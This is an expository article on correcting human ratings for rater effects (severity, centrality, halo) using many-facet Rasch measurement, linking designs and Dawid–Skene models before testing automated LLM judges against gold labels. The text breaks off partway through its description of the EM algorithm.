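# Correcting human ratings for rater effects before testing automated judges against them

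## What human ratings contain and why judges are tested against them

An automated judge is a program that scores or labels work that a person would otherwise have to read. It may grade a school essay, mark a chatbot's answer right or wrong, or rate a summary for accuracy. Most judges built today are large language models given a prompt and a scoring guide. Essay quality has no answer key, so developers check a judge by comparing its scores with people's scores.

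Some teachers mark harder than others, and some almost never give top marks. Psychologists have studied such habits since the early twentieth century under the name *rater effects*, which are systematic patterns in ratings that come from the rater and not from the work. Statisticians later built models that estimate rater effects from the pattern of scores and remove them. Some researchers who evaluate AI systems now apply these models to the human ratings used in their tests. How much this correction can achieve depends on what a rating contains.

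### The usual test of a judge

To test a judge, a developer has two or more people rate each item in a sample and pools their ratings into a single *gold label*, usually by mean, median or majority vote. The judge scores the same items, and the developer reports how well the two sets of scores match. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, describe this as common practice in software engineering. In the social sciences, *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) found that comparison with gold labels was the most common check on measurements made by language models, and that people had produced most of those labels. Some of the human samples were very small, in one case 50 posts out of 68,000. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, is a typical example. At least two annotators marked each of 300 answers correct or incorrect, the judge matched the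 gold label 92.67% of the time, and the developers concluded that the judge was reliable.

That percentage is *accuracy*, or exact agreement, the share of items on which the judge matches the gold label. *Cohen's kappa* discounts the agreement that two scorers would reach by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for anything worse. *Quadratic weighted kappa* (QWK) is a version for ordered scores that penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-point miss counts four times as much as a one-point miss. *Pearson's r*, the ordinary correlation, measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and *Spearman's rho* measures how closely their rank orders match. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers 65 studies of essay grading by language models.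 QWK was the most common measure, with values from 0.00 to 0.97, followed by Pearson's r.

The choice of agreement measure can change the conclusion about a judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a dataset on which raw agreement was 0.80 but kappa was 0.59, because one category dominated. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports an average gap between exact agreement and kappa of 38.6 percentage points on one benchmark and 10.2 on another.

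Correlations do not show whether a judge is consistently too harsh or too lenient. If a judge gives every essay ten points less than the gold label, its correlation with the gold label is 1 but its accuracy is zero. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve language models score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving examination. Their correlations with the human scores all fell between .47 and .56, but the harshest and most lenient models differed by 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. For this reason, *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, reports the absolute size of the judge's errors and its agreement on pass or fail alongside the correlations.

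Since people also disagree with each other, researchers often compare a judge's agreement with humans to the agreement between humans. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a judge that looked for memorised answers reached a kappa of 0.77 with the pooled label of five experts, while pairs of experts ranged from 0.62 to 0.88. The paper concludes that the judges are fit to score the benchmark at scale. Such a comparison favours the judge, as He and colleagues point out, because pooling smooths out the noise of individual raters. The judge is compared with this steadier label, while each human is compared with one other noisy human. This bias probably mattered little in the physics case, since the judges also agreed with each single expert at 0.66 to 0.88. To remove it, He and colleagues hold out one rater at a time and compare that person with the median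 of the rest. On three software benchmarks, the best judges from the original studies then scored below the human level overall.

Even with a fairer baseline, the gold label itself remains unexamined. On one of those benchmarks, six people rated 400 descriptions of code changes from 0 to 4. On nearly half of the descriptions, the highest and lowest ratings were at least two points apart, a spread that the median does not show. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) argue more generally in *Rating the Raters* that agreement with gold labels combines the effects of the work, the questions asked about it and the rater in one number.

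### Four parts of a rating

A rating is easier to reason about as the sum of four parts: the quality it was meant to measure, a bias shared by the whole panel, the individual rater's systematic effect, and random error. This division follows *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026), which splits a label into its true value, an error that the item tends to provoke in everyone, a stable tendency of the annotator, and momentary noise. Shared bias is slightly broader than the paper's item error because it also includes any taste or leniency that the panel brings to every item.

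The invented scores below, on a ten-point scale, show how the parts combine. Essay A is short and deserves a 6. Essay B is long and padded and deserves a 5, but all three raters give it two points too many because they favor long essays. Rater 1 is one point harsher than the panel average, and Rater 3 is one point more lenient.

| Essay | Rater | Deserved score | Shared bias | Rater's own effect | Random error | Rating given |
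|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 5 |
| A | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 7 |
| A | 3 | 6 | 0 | +1 | −1 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 5 | +2 | −1 | +1 | 7 |
| B | 2 | 5 | +2 | 0 | −1 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 5 | +2 | +1 | 0 | 8 |

An analyst sees only the last column. The mean rating is 6 for Essay A and 7 for Essay B, so the worse essay scores higher. The raters' effects cancel because all three people graded both essays, and the random errors happen to cancel too. The length bonus remains at full size, and adding a fourth rater with the same preference for length would not have reduced it.

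Chew and colleagues looked for these parts in real labels. Four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from the other in 500 pairs, and two months later they reviewed the labels and the reasons given for them. The tendency to err varied most between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the log-odds scale), less between annotators (0.30) and least between rounds (0.22). But the analysis counted any departure from the consensus label as an error, so a mistake that all four annotators made together would have counted as correct. The item figure therefore shows how much items differ in how far they divide people, but it does not estimate shared bias.

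### Severity, centrality and halo

*Severity* is a rater's tendency to score lower than other raters for work of the same quality; the opposite is leniency. Thomas Eckes's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (Council of Europe, 2009) gives an example in which eighteen trained specialists graded essays on four levels for a test of German as a foreign language. Raters 13 and 03 agreed on only five of the 21 essays they both graded, and Rater 03 gave the higher grade on the other sixteen. They ranked the essays fairly similarly (a correlation of .66), so they disagreed mostly about how strict to be.

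Rater 13 agreed much more closely with Rater 16, matching on 12 of 20 essays with a correlation of .84. Eckes estimated the severity of all eighteen raters and found that these two were the harshest, so they agreed partly because both were harsh. Such agreement would usually be taken as a sign that both raters are accurate, a general problem that Eckes calls the "agreement–accuracy paradox".

Raters also differ in severity outside language tests. Medical examiners call strict colleagues hawks and lenient ones doves, and McManus, Thompson and Mollon (2006), in *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*, set out to measure the difference among 1,259 examiners in a British examination for physicians. In *Getting on the Same Page*, Hartwell and Campion (2016) suggest that job interviewers may be severe out of caution, because a bad hire costs more than missing a good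 candidate. Peer reviewers also vary in severity, but this is hard to detect from one reviewer's scores. *What Can Natural Language Processing Do for Peer Review?* (2024) notes that each reviewer normally sees only a small subset of the submissions. Low scores could therefore come from either a strict reviewer or a weak batch of papers.

*Centrality* is a rater's habit of avoiding the ends of the scale. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, give the example of a rater who uses only 3, 4 and 5 on a scale of 1 to 7. Real differences in quality then produce only small differences in ratings, and a good system looks much like a mediocre one.

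Many middling scores are only weak evidence of centrality, though. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, studied first-round reviews at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. By 2025, six ratings in ten were a 5 or a 6, the grades just below and above the acceptance threshold, and the share of 8s, a clear accept, had fallen from 12.0% to 7.8% in two years. Either reviewers had become reluctant to praise or a larger share of the papers was middling, and we cannot tell which from the ratings. If reviewers had become reluctant, the change affected much of the pool, so comparing them with one another would not reveal it.

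*Halo* occurs when a rater's overall impression affects the scores for criteria that should be rated separately. A grader who admires an essay's argument may also mark its spelling up. Klusmann, Knorr and Hampe (2022), in *Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings*, tested how early such an impression forms in selection interviews at a medical school in Hamburg. Raters recorded their first impression of an applicant within thirty seconds, before the interview task began. This first impression correlated .49 with the rating for the five-minute task that followed.

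Some of that may be sound judgement. First impressions and task ratings both weakly predicted how the students did in tests of communication 18 months later, and combining the two didn't improve the prediction. Scores on different criteria can also correlate because the abilities do, as people who argue well often spell well. The review *Nature and consequences of halo error* finds true and illusory halo so hard to separate that it proposes a moratorium on using halo indices as outcome measures in applied research. High correlations between criteria are therefore weak evidence of rater error.

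### Three meanings of "ground truth"

Researchers call the gold label "ground truth", which can mean three things. The *panel score* is the score these particular raters gave the item. The *average-rater score* is what a typical member of the same pool would give, with individual quirks and random error averaged out. The *deserved score* is what the work should receive under the stated standard.

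In the example of the invented essays, the three kinds of score differ. Suppose the budget had allowed one rater per essay, and Rater 1 graded Essay A while Rater 3 graded Essay B. The panel scores are then 5 for A and 8 for B. Correcting for Rater 1's harshness and Rater 3's leniency changes them to 6 and 7, which are the average-rater scores. The deserved scores are 6 and 5. The correction brings both scores closer to the deserved ones, but it still ranks Essay B above Essay A, which deserves the higher score.

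Users of rater-effect models often define their target this way. Eckes describes a "fair score" as the score an examinee would have got from a rater of average severity. *Pass/fail decisions and standards*, a study of clinical examinations, uses "fair" for the expected result with a typical examiner in a typical station. Others use the average in place of the truth because they have nothing else. Hartwell and Campion treat the mean rating across all interviewers as an "aggregate true score". Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody observes a paper's true quality, and take quality to be whatever the paper's reviewers share.

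Even that more modest target differs from agreement within a panel. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated reviewers revising their scores after discussion, without adding any new information about the papers. For 2025, the correlation between two reviews of a paper rose from 0.15 to 0.26, but the share of selected papers that belonged in the top 32% by the study's definition of quality fell from 61.3% to 57.7%.

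Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish make a larger claim, that rater models can separate "true output quality from rater behavior". If true quality means the score an output deserves, this holds only when the average rater in the pool applies the standard correctly. They also observe that raters can be consistent but inaccurate, and that AI developers often hire from crowdsourcing networks, whose workers may have less training and motivation than the career raters at large testing companies. For some criteria, such as the conciseness of a code summary, a deserved score may not exist. He et al. doubt that it does, and call the habit of treating a pooled label as uniquely correct the "ground-truth illusion".

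Rater-effect models estimate the average-rater score, so a judge tested against their output is tested against that score. The open question is how close the average-rater score comes to the deserved one. Three families of models supply the estimates. Many-facet Rasch measurement places the quality of each piece of work and the severity of each rater on the same scale. Dawid–Skene and related latent-truth models work with categories, and estimate each item's most probable true class and the mistakes each rater typically makes. Generalizability theory estimates how much of the spread in scores comes from the work, the raters, and other sources such as the task or the occasion.

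## Many-facet Rasch measurement: estimating severity and removing it

Many-facet Rasch measurement grew out of a model for tests with right and wrong answers. In 1960 the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch described a person's chance of answering a question correctly with two numbers, the person's ability and the question's difficulty:

log(P / (1 − P)) = ability − difficulty

P is the probability of a correct answer, and P / (1 − P) is the odds. The unit of the scale is the *logit*, the natural logarithm of the odds. If ability equals difficulty, the logarithm is 0 and the person has a 50% chance of answering correctly. An advantage of one logit raises the chance to 73%, and two logits raise it to 88%.

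Ratings need a larger model, because they usually have more than two levels and depend on who gives them. Other psychometricians extended Rasch's model to ordered scores, and in 1989 John Michael Linacre added the rater. Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*, part of the manual for Linacre's program Facets, traces these steps. With one criterion term and one rater term, the model is:

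log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = quality − criterion difficulty − rater severity − thresholdₖ

The left side compares Pₖ, the probability that a rater gives an output the score k on a criterion, with Pₖ₋₁, the probability of a score one point lower. On the right, *quality* is the latent quality of the output, which the analyst wants to estimate. *Criterion difficulty* is higher for criteria on which good scores are rare. For example, if most summaries read smoothly but few are complete, completeness is more difficult than fluency. *Rater severity* is higher for harsher raters. The *threshold* is the extra difficulty of moving up from score k − 1 to score k. A five-point scale has four thresholds, and if the last one is high, few outputs get a 5 from any rater.

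Each source of variation in the equation is a *facet*. All facets share the logit scale, so one logit of extra severity cancels one logit of extra quality. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies the same equation to AI-generated summaries scored from 1 to 5 on several dimensions, with separate fits for human and language-model raters.

A scale with only two categories, fail and pass, shows how severity works. Suppose an output has a quality of 1, and the criterion difficulty and the threshold are both 0. For a lenient rater with a severity of −0.5, the log-odds of a pass are 1 − (−0.5) = 1.5, which means odds of about 4.5 to 1, or a probability of 0.82. For a harsh rater with a severity of +0.5, the log-odds are 0.5 and the probability is 0.62. The raters differ by one logit on every output, but this changes the probability of a pass less when the work is very good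 or very bad. For an output with a quality of 4, the probability is 0.99 with the lenient rater and 0.97 with the harsh one.

### From ratings to fair scores

The analyst must estimate everything on the right side of the equation from the ratings alone. Facets starts from rough guesses and calculates the expected total score for each rater and each output. If a rater gave fewer points than expected, the program raises its estimate of that rater's severity. If an output received more points than expected, the program raises its estimate of that output's quality. It repeats these adjustments until the expected totals match the observed ones. The resulting estimates are the ones that make the observed ratings most probable under the model. The calculation uses only the ratings that exist, so missing ratings don't need to be filled in.

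Because the estimates depend on totals, the correction can change the ranking of outputs only when different outputs had different raters. If every rater scores every output on every criterion, two outputs with the same total get the same estimated quality, and the ranking is the same as for plain averages. Most rating projects cannot afford that many ratings, so some outputs get harsher raters than others.

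The data cannot determine where zero lies on the scale, because adding one logit to the quality of every output and the severity of every rater leaves the differences between them, and therefore the predicted ratings, unchanged. Analysts usually set the average severity to zero. A severity of +0.5 then means half a logit harsher than the panel's average, and even a panel made up entirely of harsh raters has an average severity of zero. Eckes notes in his Council of Europe chapter that an analyst who suspects the whole group of being harsh or lenient needs benchmark ratings or some other outside anchor.

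In Eckes's German essay data, the eighteen trained raters ranged in severity from −2.24 to 2.40 logits. This spread of 4.64 logits was almost a third of the spread in the examinees' proficiency (14.93 logits), and the real differences in severity were more than six times the typical estimation error.

Most readers find logits hard to interpret, so analysts convert the estimated quality into a fair score on the original scale, which is the score expected from a rater of average severity. In an example from Eckes, the scale had four levels, scored 2 to 5, with thresholds of −3.60, −0.10 and 3.70. Examinee 111 happened to get the two harshest raters in the panel. Their six ratings averaged 4.33, which rounded to level 4 under the test's rules. The model estimated the examinee's proficiency at 5.38 logits. For a rater of average severity and a criterion of average difficulty, the log-odds of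 a 5 against a 4 are 5.38 − 3.70 = 1.68. Calculated across all four levels, the probabilities are 0.84 for a 5, 0.16 for a 4 and almost 0 for the other two. The fair score is the average of the levels weighted by these probabilities, 5 × 0.84 + 4 × 0.16 = 4.84, which rounds to level 5.

The same arithmetic shows where the estimate of 5.38 comes from. With the severities of the two actual raters, 2.09 and 2.40, the expected ratings are about 4.37 and 4.29. Their mean is 4.33, which is what the examinee received.

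The correction changed the final level of 53 examinees (17.3%), moving 41 down and 12 up, even though fair scores and plain averages correlated at .96 across the whole sample. Examinees with a plain average of 3.50 had fair scores from 3.04 to 4.09.

Even much smaller differences between examiners can greatly distort individual candidates' raw scores. Linacre, Wright and Lunz (1990) analysed the ratings of 287 candidates for certification as histotechnologists, who prepare tissue for the microscope. The fifteen examiners differed in severity by less than one logit. One candidate with 25 points out of 45 had an estimated ability of 0.43, and another with 33 points had 0.41. The first estimate had a standard error of 0.27, so the two candidates were practically tied, but a pass mark of 30 points would have failed the first and passed the second. Linacre and colleagues attribute the bias in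 these raw scores entirely to the combinations of examiners the candidates drew.

### Checking whether a rater fits the model

A single severity value describes a rater well only if that rater is about equally harsh throughout. *Fit statistics* test this. For each rating, the program subtracts the expected score from the observed one and divides the result by the standard deviation the model predicts. *Outfit* is the average of the squared results over all of a rater's scores. *Infit* is a version of this average that gives most weight to ratings whose outcome was hard to predict, so one bizarre score on an excellent output affects it less.

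Both statistics have an expected value of 1. In the example with two categories, the lenient rater passes the output with a probability of 0.82. A pass gives a squared value of 0.22, and a fail gives 4.48, so the average over 82 passes and 18 fails is about 1. A rater who often fails good work and passes bad work gets many large values, which raise the statistics above 1. The statistics fall below 1 when a rater's scores contain fewer surprises than the model predicts.

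By Linacre's rule of thumb, infit values between 0.5 and 1.5 are acceptable, though other researchers prefer 0.7 to 1.3. In Eckes's panel, infit ranged from 0.75 to 1.39. The harshest rater had an infit of 0.93, so this rater was consistently severe, and the model can correct for that. An erratic rater is a bigger problem because no constant adjustment can fix the scores.

Low values are not always a good sign, because they may come from raters who score cautiously, let one overall impression decide every criterion, or copy a partner. *Rating, Judges and Fairness* (Linacre, 1998) describes how examination rules can encourage this. Many boards send work to a third rater when the first two differ by more than one point, and they may dismiss raters who disagree too often. Raters learn to avoid the ends of the scale when in doubt, since a middling score is rarely far from anyone else's. Their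 ratings become very predictable, the model places the thresholds far apart, and the reported reliability is high because of the pressure to agree.

Fit statistics compare a rater with the pattern in the rest of the ratings. They can expose an unusual rater, but a bias that everyone shares is part of the pattern and causes no misfit.

The thresholds offer a separate check on the rating scale. Normally each step up is harder than the one before. If a later threshold lies below an earlier one, the score between them is not the most likely score at any level of quality. Sachdeva and Boudol found that when nine language models annotated social media comments for hate speech, the thresholds had no consistent order on the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide. The models still agreed well with each other. Their Krippendorff's alpha (a measure of agreement that allows for chance)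 was 0.758 on the violence question. So high agreement does not prove that raters can use all the points of a scale. Human annotators had similar trouble with the genocide question, and the dataset's creators merged its five answers into two.

### Raters who differ in more than severity

The standard model estimates one number for each rater, their severity. It does not model centrality directly, so analysts have to detect it afterwards from other statistics (Eckes and Jin, 2021). The simplest extension estimates a separate set of thresholds for each rater.

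Suppose raters P and Q both have a severity of 0 and use a five-point scale. P's thresholds are at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and Q's are twice as far apart, at −3, −1, 1 and 3. For an output with a quality of 2, P's most likely score is 5, with a probability of 0.57. Q's most likely score is 4, and the probability of a 5 is only 0.21. Q avoids the bottom of the scale in the same way when an output is poor. Wide spacing is therefore a sign of centrality, and the standard deviation of a rater's thresholds can serve as an index of it. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish use this index on ratings of machine-written summaries, though one passage of their paper associates centrality with narrow spacing, which is backwards for this model and conflicts with how they read the index. Infit and the spread of a rater's scores are other possible indices, and Jin and Eckes (2022) compared them with the threshold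 index in simulations.

Personal thresholds require a lot of data. A common guideline, also from Linacre, is to have at least 30 ratings per rater and 10 in each score category. With personal thresholds, each rater needs at least 10 ratings in every category. In the histotechnology examination, the lowest score made up 3% of all ratings, and only five of the fifteen examiners gave it ten times or more, although some had scored hundreds of answers. When Linacre and colleagues gave each examiner a personal scale, the candidates' ranking barely changed, correlating .998 with the old one. However, these examiners were thoroughly trained and used the scale in similar ways.

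Raters also differ in consistency, meaning how reliably they give similar scores to work of similar quality. Uto and Ueno, in *A generalized many-facet Rasch model and its Bayesian estimation*, handle this by multiplying the right side of the equation by a consistency value for the rater and another value for how well the task separates strong work from weak:

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = rater consistency × task discrimination × (quality − task difficulty − rater severity − rater's thresholdₖ)

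A low consistency value pulls the log-odds toward zero, so good and bad work get more similar scores. On a single output, this can look like severity. A rater with a consistency of 0.5 and a severity of 0 has a 0.62 probability of passing an output of quality 1, the same as the harsh rater in the earlier example. For an output of quality −1, the harsh rater's probability falls to 0.18, but the inconsistent rater's is still 0.38. The program can separate severity from inconsistency only if both raters have scored work across a range of quality.

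Uto and Ueno tested the model on simulated data in which ten raters scored 30 examinees on five tasks. When six of the raters gave random scores half of the time, the generalized model's ability estimates were typically off by 0.18 standard deviations of ability, compared with 0.26 for a model with personal thresholds but no consistency values. When only two raters were aberrant, overusing a few categories, the simpler model did slightly better (0.125 against 0.129). Extra parameters help if they describe real differences between raters, but otherwise they leave less data for estimating each parameter. Even in the worst case, the simpler model's estimates correlated .96 with the true abilities, so the generalized model improved individual estimates more than the overall ranking.

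The same researchers then asked ten students to grade essays in prescribed ways. The model correctly identified the two who were told to be strict and the one who was told to be generous. Three others had at most fifteen seconds to read each essay. The researchers expected them to be inconsistent, but their estimated consistency was not low. A quick glance may have been enough to rank these essays much as the other raters did. If so, a good consistency value is weak evidence of careful reading.

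Severity may also change along the scale. An examiner might score weak and strong work normally but hesitate to award the lowest passing grade. *When Cut Scores Impact Human Ratings*, a conference paper on this problem, adds a term to the standard model for each combination of rater and threshold. In its simulations, leaving out these terms biased the estimates of both overall severity and the thresholds. On real essay ratings, the extended model fitted better than the standard one. This matters for judges that make pass or fail decisions, because a rater of average overall severity can still be harsh at the pass mark.

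### Is misfit a fault in the data or in the model?

When ratings fit a Rasch model poorly, Rasch analysts keep the model and question the data, whereas statisticians usually change the model until it describes the data. According to Winsteps, ratings that do not fit the model give a distorted picture of the quality being measured. Sachdeva and Boudol likewise treat poor fit as information about the questions, the raters or the concept, and not as a reason to adjust the model. A Rasch analyst who finds poor fit looks for a cause, such as an ambiguous scoring guide, and then retrains the rater, merges categories or removes the affected ratings.

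The argument for this strictness is that it makes comparisons between outputs fair. In Linacre's model, a rater's severity lowers the log-odds for two outputs by the same amount, so it cancels when we compare them. If one output is a logit better than another, the difference is one logit with every rater. Under the generalized model, the same difference becomes two logits for a rater with a consistency of 2 and half a logit for a rater with a consistency of 0.5. Linacre and colleagues also object to personal thresholds because the analyst has to estimate how each new rater uses the scale, as well as how severe the rater is.

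But this advantage exists only if the raters behave as the model assumes. If some are erratic, the standard model still gives their scores the same weight as anyone else's, and the simulations show how this harms the estimates. Removing the ratings that fit badly is also risky. The remaining data will fit better whether or not they are more accurate, and an unexpected score may come from the one rater who noticed a factual error.

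The choice between the two models matters in practice if it changes the gold labels. The models produced nearly the same labels for the trained histotechnology examiners, but different ones when many simulated raters scored at random. Temporary crowd workers probably fall somewhere between these cases, which is a good reason to fit both models and look closely at the outputs whose labels change.

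### Linking raters to one another

None of these models can separate a harsh rater from a poor batch of outputs unless the ratings overlap. Suppose Rater A scores one set of outputs and Rater B scores another. A passes 62% and B passes 82%. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that all outputs in a set are equally good and that the other terms are 0. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Quality of A's outputs | Severity of A | Quality of B's outputs | Severity of B | A's pass rate | B's pass rate |
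|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The raters are equally severe | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 62% | 82% |
| The outputs are equally good | 1 | +0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 62% | 82% |
| A's outputs are better | 2 | +1.5 | 0 | −1.5 | 62% | 82% |

All three rows predict the same ratings, and in all three the severities average zero. Collecting more ratings in the same way would not help. The usual diagnostics would not reveal the problem either, because a lack of overlap has no effect on fit statistics or standard errors, as Winsteps' *Subset connectedness* explains. The program prints one of infinitely many equally good solutions. Facets runs a separate check for this problem and lists the groups of raters or outputs that should not be compared with each other.

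The remedy is *linking*, which means having raters score some of the same outputs. If A and B do this, a difference between their pass rates on the shared outputs cannot come from quality. Pass rates of 62% and 82% on equally good shared outputs would show that A is one logit harsher, and the program could then apply this difference to everything else they rated. The overlap can be indirect. If A shares outputs with C, and C shares others with B, all three raters are on one scale.

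Linacre (1997), in *Judging Plans and Facets*, shows how little overlap between raters is necessary. In his example, 32 students each wrote three essays, and twelve raters were available to score them. Having every rater score every essay requires 1,152 ratings. A rotating plan in which raters share only some of the essays requires 180. The smallest plan requires 96, one for each essay, and still puts all twelve raters on one scale. Using fewer ratings makes the estimates less precise.

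The smallest plan works because each student's three essays go to three different raters, and the model assumes that the student has the same ability in all three. Most AI evaluations cannot rely on this. If each output has its own quality, an output rated by only one person does not link that person to any other rater. Adding criteria does not help, because the same person usually scores them all. Treating all of one AI system's outputs as equally good would create links, but it would also ignore the differences between outputs that the gold labels are supposed to record.

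Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five raters per output, but warn that even this is not enough if separate groups of raters never score the same work. According to *Rating, Judges and Fairness*, raters can avoid this problem by working in pairs that keep changing or by all scoring a common set of benchmark items. Winsteps advises testing the planned design on made-up ratings before collecting real ones, because a missing link between groups of raters is easy to add at that stage.

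Groups of raters can also be linked by too few ratings. In Eckes's data, the seventeen regular raters formed three groups that shared no essays. An eighteenth rater linked the groups by scoring two essays from each of the seventeen. One group contained only Raters 02 and 04, so the estimate of their severity relative to the other groups depended on four essays, or twelve ratings by the linking rater. The linking rater's severity, estimated from all 102 of their ratings, had a standard error of 0.20 logits. Standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings, so twelve ratings alone would give an error of nearly 0.6. The standard errors reported for Raters 02 and 04 are only 0.24 and 0.23, which suggests that these figures leave out most of the uncertainty in the link.

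### Random assignment in place of links

If there are no links, random assignment can partly replace them. It gives raters batches of about the same average quality when the batches are large, so the analyst can attribute differences in average ratings to severity. Small batches make this imprecise. If quality has a standard deviation of two logits and each rater scores 20 outputs, the average quality of two batches will typically differ by about 0.6 logits by chance.

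Without random assignment, this shortcut can make the labels worse. Suppose, as in the first row of the table, that A and B are equally severe but B received better outputs, perhaps because a manager gave B the easier topics. An analyst who assumes that the batches are equally good will conclude that the second row is true, and will add half a logit to each of A's outputs and subtract half a logit from each of B's. This correction erases the real difference in quality that the raw pass rates reflected.

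Methods that avoid modelling individual raters are also subject to this condition. Maris and Bechger (2003), in *Two Methods For The Practical Analysis Of Rating Data*, doubt that researchers understand individual raters well enough to model them. In their simplest method, two randomly chosen raters mark each performance as adequate or inadequate, and the analyst keeps only the marks on which they agree. If each rater is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the agreed marks are right 94% of the time. But the method reduces accuracy on performances that mislead most raters. If each rater is right 40% of the time, the agreed marks are right only 31% of the time.

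Maris and Bechger tried their approach on a speaking examination in Dutch as a second language. The organisers had assigned raters according to availability, and each rater heard all of a candidate's answers. Maris and Bechger acknowledged that this violated their assumption of random assignment, but analysed the data as if it held, to illustrate the approach. Few rating projects assign raters at random, so outputs scored by more than one rater are usually a safer basis for a correction.

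When shared outputs link the raters well, outputs need not be assigned to raters at random, because the ratings of the shared outputs directly show how much the raters differ in severity. However, each rater must be as severe toward the shared outputs as toward the rest. This assumption fails if raters treat some groups of writers or kinds of work more harshly.

### How many ratings an output needs

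Links make it possible to estimate severity, but the estimate for a single output can still be very uncertain. The examinees Eckes reports on in detail each had six ratings, from two raters on three criteria, and the standard error of their proficiency estimates was about 0.8 logits. The boundary between levels 4 and 5 was at 3.76 logits. The correction promoted Examinee 111 to level 5, which looks fairly safe because the estimate of 5.38 was two standard errors above the boundary. It also promoted Examinee 091, whose estimate of 4.12 was less than half a standard error above it, and moved Examinee 230 down from level 4 to level 3 on an equally narrow margin.

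Eckes concludes that the analysis prevented the possible misclassification of about one examinee in six. Some of those examinees were probably moved to the wrong level, though, because the correction removes the effect of having a harsh or lenient rater but leaves the random error in each rating.

Many AI datasets have fewer ratings per output than this. By the same square-root rule, two ratings on a single criterion would give a standard error of about 1.4 logits. An output that gets the top score from every rater has no finite estimate, because any sufficiently high quality would explain its ratings. Eighteen of Eckes's examinees received either the highest or the lowest level on every criterion from their regular raters.

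Rating more outputs does not solve this problem. In simulations by Uto and Ueno, every rater scored every examinee on three tasks. With five raters, the typical error in estimated ability was 0.23 standard deviations, whether there were 30 examinees or 100. With 30 examinees and 30 raters, it fell to 0.11. Rating more outputs improves the estimates of the raters, but improving the estimate of an output's quality takes more ratings of that output. A developer with a fixed budget has to divide it between rating more outputs and collecting more ratings of each. If each output has only a few ratings, random error in those ratings will lower the judge's measured agreement, and correcting for severity cannot remove that error.

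## Dawid–Skene and related models: inferring a hidden true label

Rasch models place quality on a continuous scale and subtract each rater's severity. But many human labels are categories, such as correct or incorrect, or hateful or harmless. The standard model for such labels comes from medicine, where doctors make mistakes when they compile a patient's record and often nobody knows the right answer. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates in such cases from the observers' records alone.

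In their model, every item belongs to one of K classes that nobody observes. The *prevalence* of a class is the share of items that belong to it. Each rater has a *confusion matrix*, with one row for each true class, which contains the probability of each label the rater might give. Here are the matrices of two invented raters who mark work as pass or fail:

| True class | Severe rater: pass | Severe rater: fail | Lenient rater: pass | Lenient rater: fail |
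|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Poor | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

If half of the work is good, both raters are right 84% of the time, but their labels differ in how strong they are as evidence. The severe rater passes good work 35 times as often as poor work, so a pass from this rater is strong evidence of quality. A fail is weaker evidence, because this rater fails poor work only about three times as often as good work. For the lenient rater, a fail is the stronger evidence. Severity therefore appears in the matrix as a higher rate of failing good work than of passing poor work. On a longer scale, a severe rater's matrix has large entries on the low-score side of the diagonal, and the matrix of a rater with centrality has large entries in the middle columns.

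A confusion matrix can also describe a rater who is strict only about the top score, which a single severity value cannot do. But it needs more parameters. Each row must add up to 1, so each rater has K × (K − 1) free probabilities, which is two for pass or fail and 20 for a five-point scale.

### From votes to a probable class

For one item, the probability of the labels it received is

Σₖ prevalenceₖ × Πⱼ P(rater j gives the observed label, if the true class is k)

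For each possible class, the formula multiplies the class's prevalence by the probability of every rater's label given that class, then adds up the results. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023), whose software fits the model, multiplies these sums over all items to get the likelihood of the whole dataset. Multiplying the raters' probabilities is correct only under *conditional independence*, which means that once an item's true class is known, one rater's error gives no information about another's.

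If the prevalence and the confusion matrices are known, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each class for an item. Suppose that half of all answers are correct and that three raters, with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 on both classes, vote yes, no and no on whether an answer is correct. The first rater is nine times as likely to vote yes on a correct answer as on an incorrect one (0.9 / 0.1). Each of the other two is two-thirds as likely to vote no on a correct answer as on an incorrect one (0.4 / 0.6). The odds that the answer is correct are therefore 9 × (2/3)² = 4, or a probability of 0.8, whereas a majority vote would label it incorrect.

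On the log-odds scale, each vote adds or subtracts log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the rater's accuracy. The first rater's vote has a weight of 2.20 and each of the others has a weight of 0.41, so it takes six of the weaker raters to outvote the strong one. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, uses the same weights to combine language-model judges and points out that below 50% accuracy the weight becomes negative, which reverses the vote. A rater with an accuracy of 0.3 is therefore exactly as useful as one with an accuracy of 0.7.

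### Estimating accuracy and truth together

In practice, nobody knows the accuracies. We could calculate them if we knew the true classes, and we could calculate the probable classes if we knew the accuracies. Dawid and Skene solve this with *expectation-maximization* (EM), which alternates between the two:

1. Give each item a provisional class by majority vote.
2. Treat the provisional classes as true. Set the prevalence to each class's share of the items, and fill in each rater's confusion matrix by counting the labels the rater gave to items of each class. This is the M-step.
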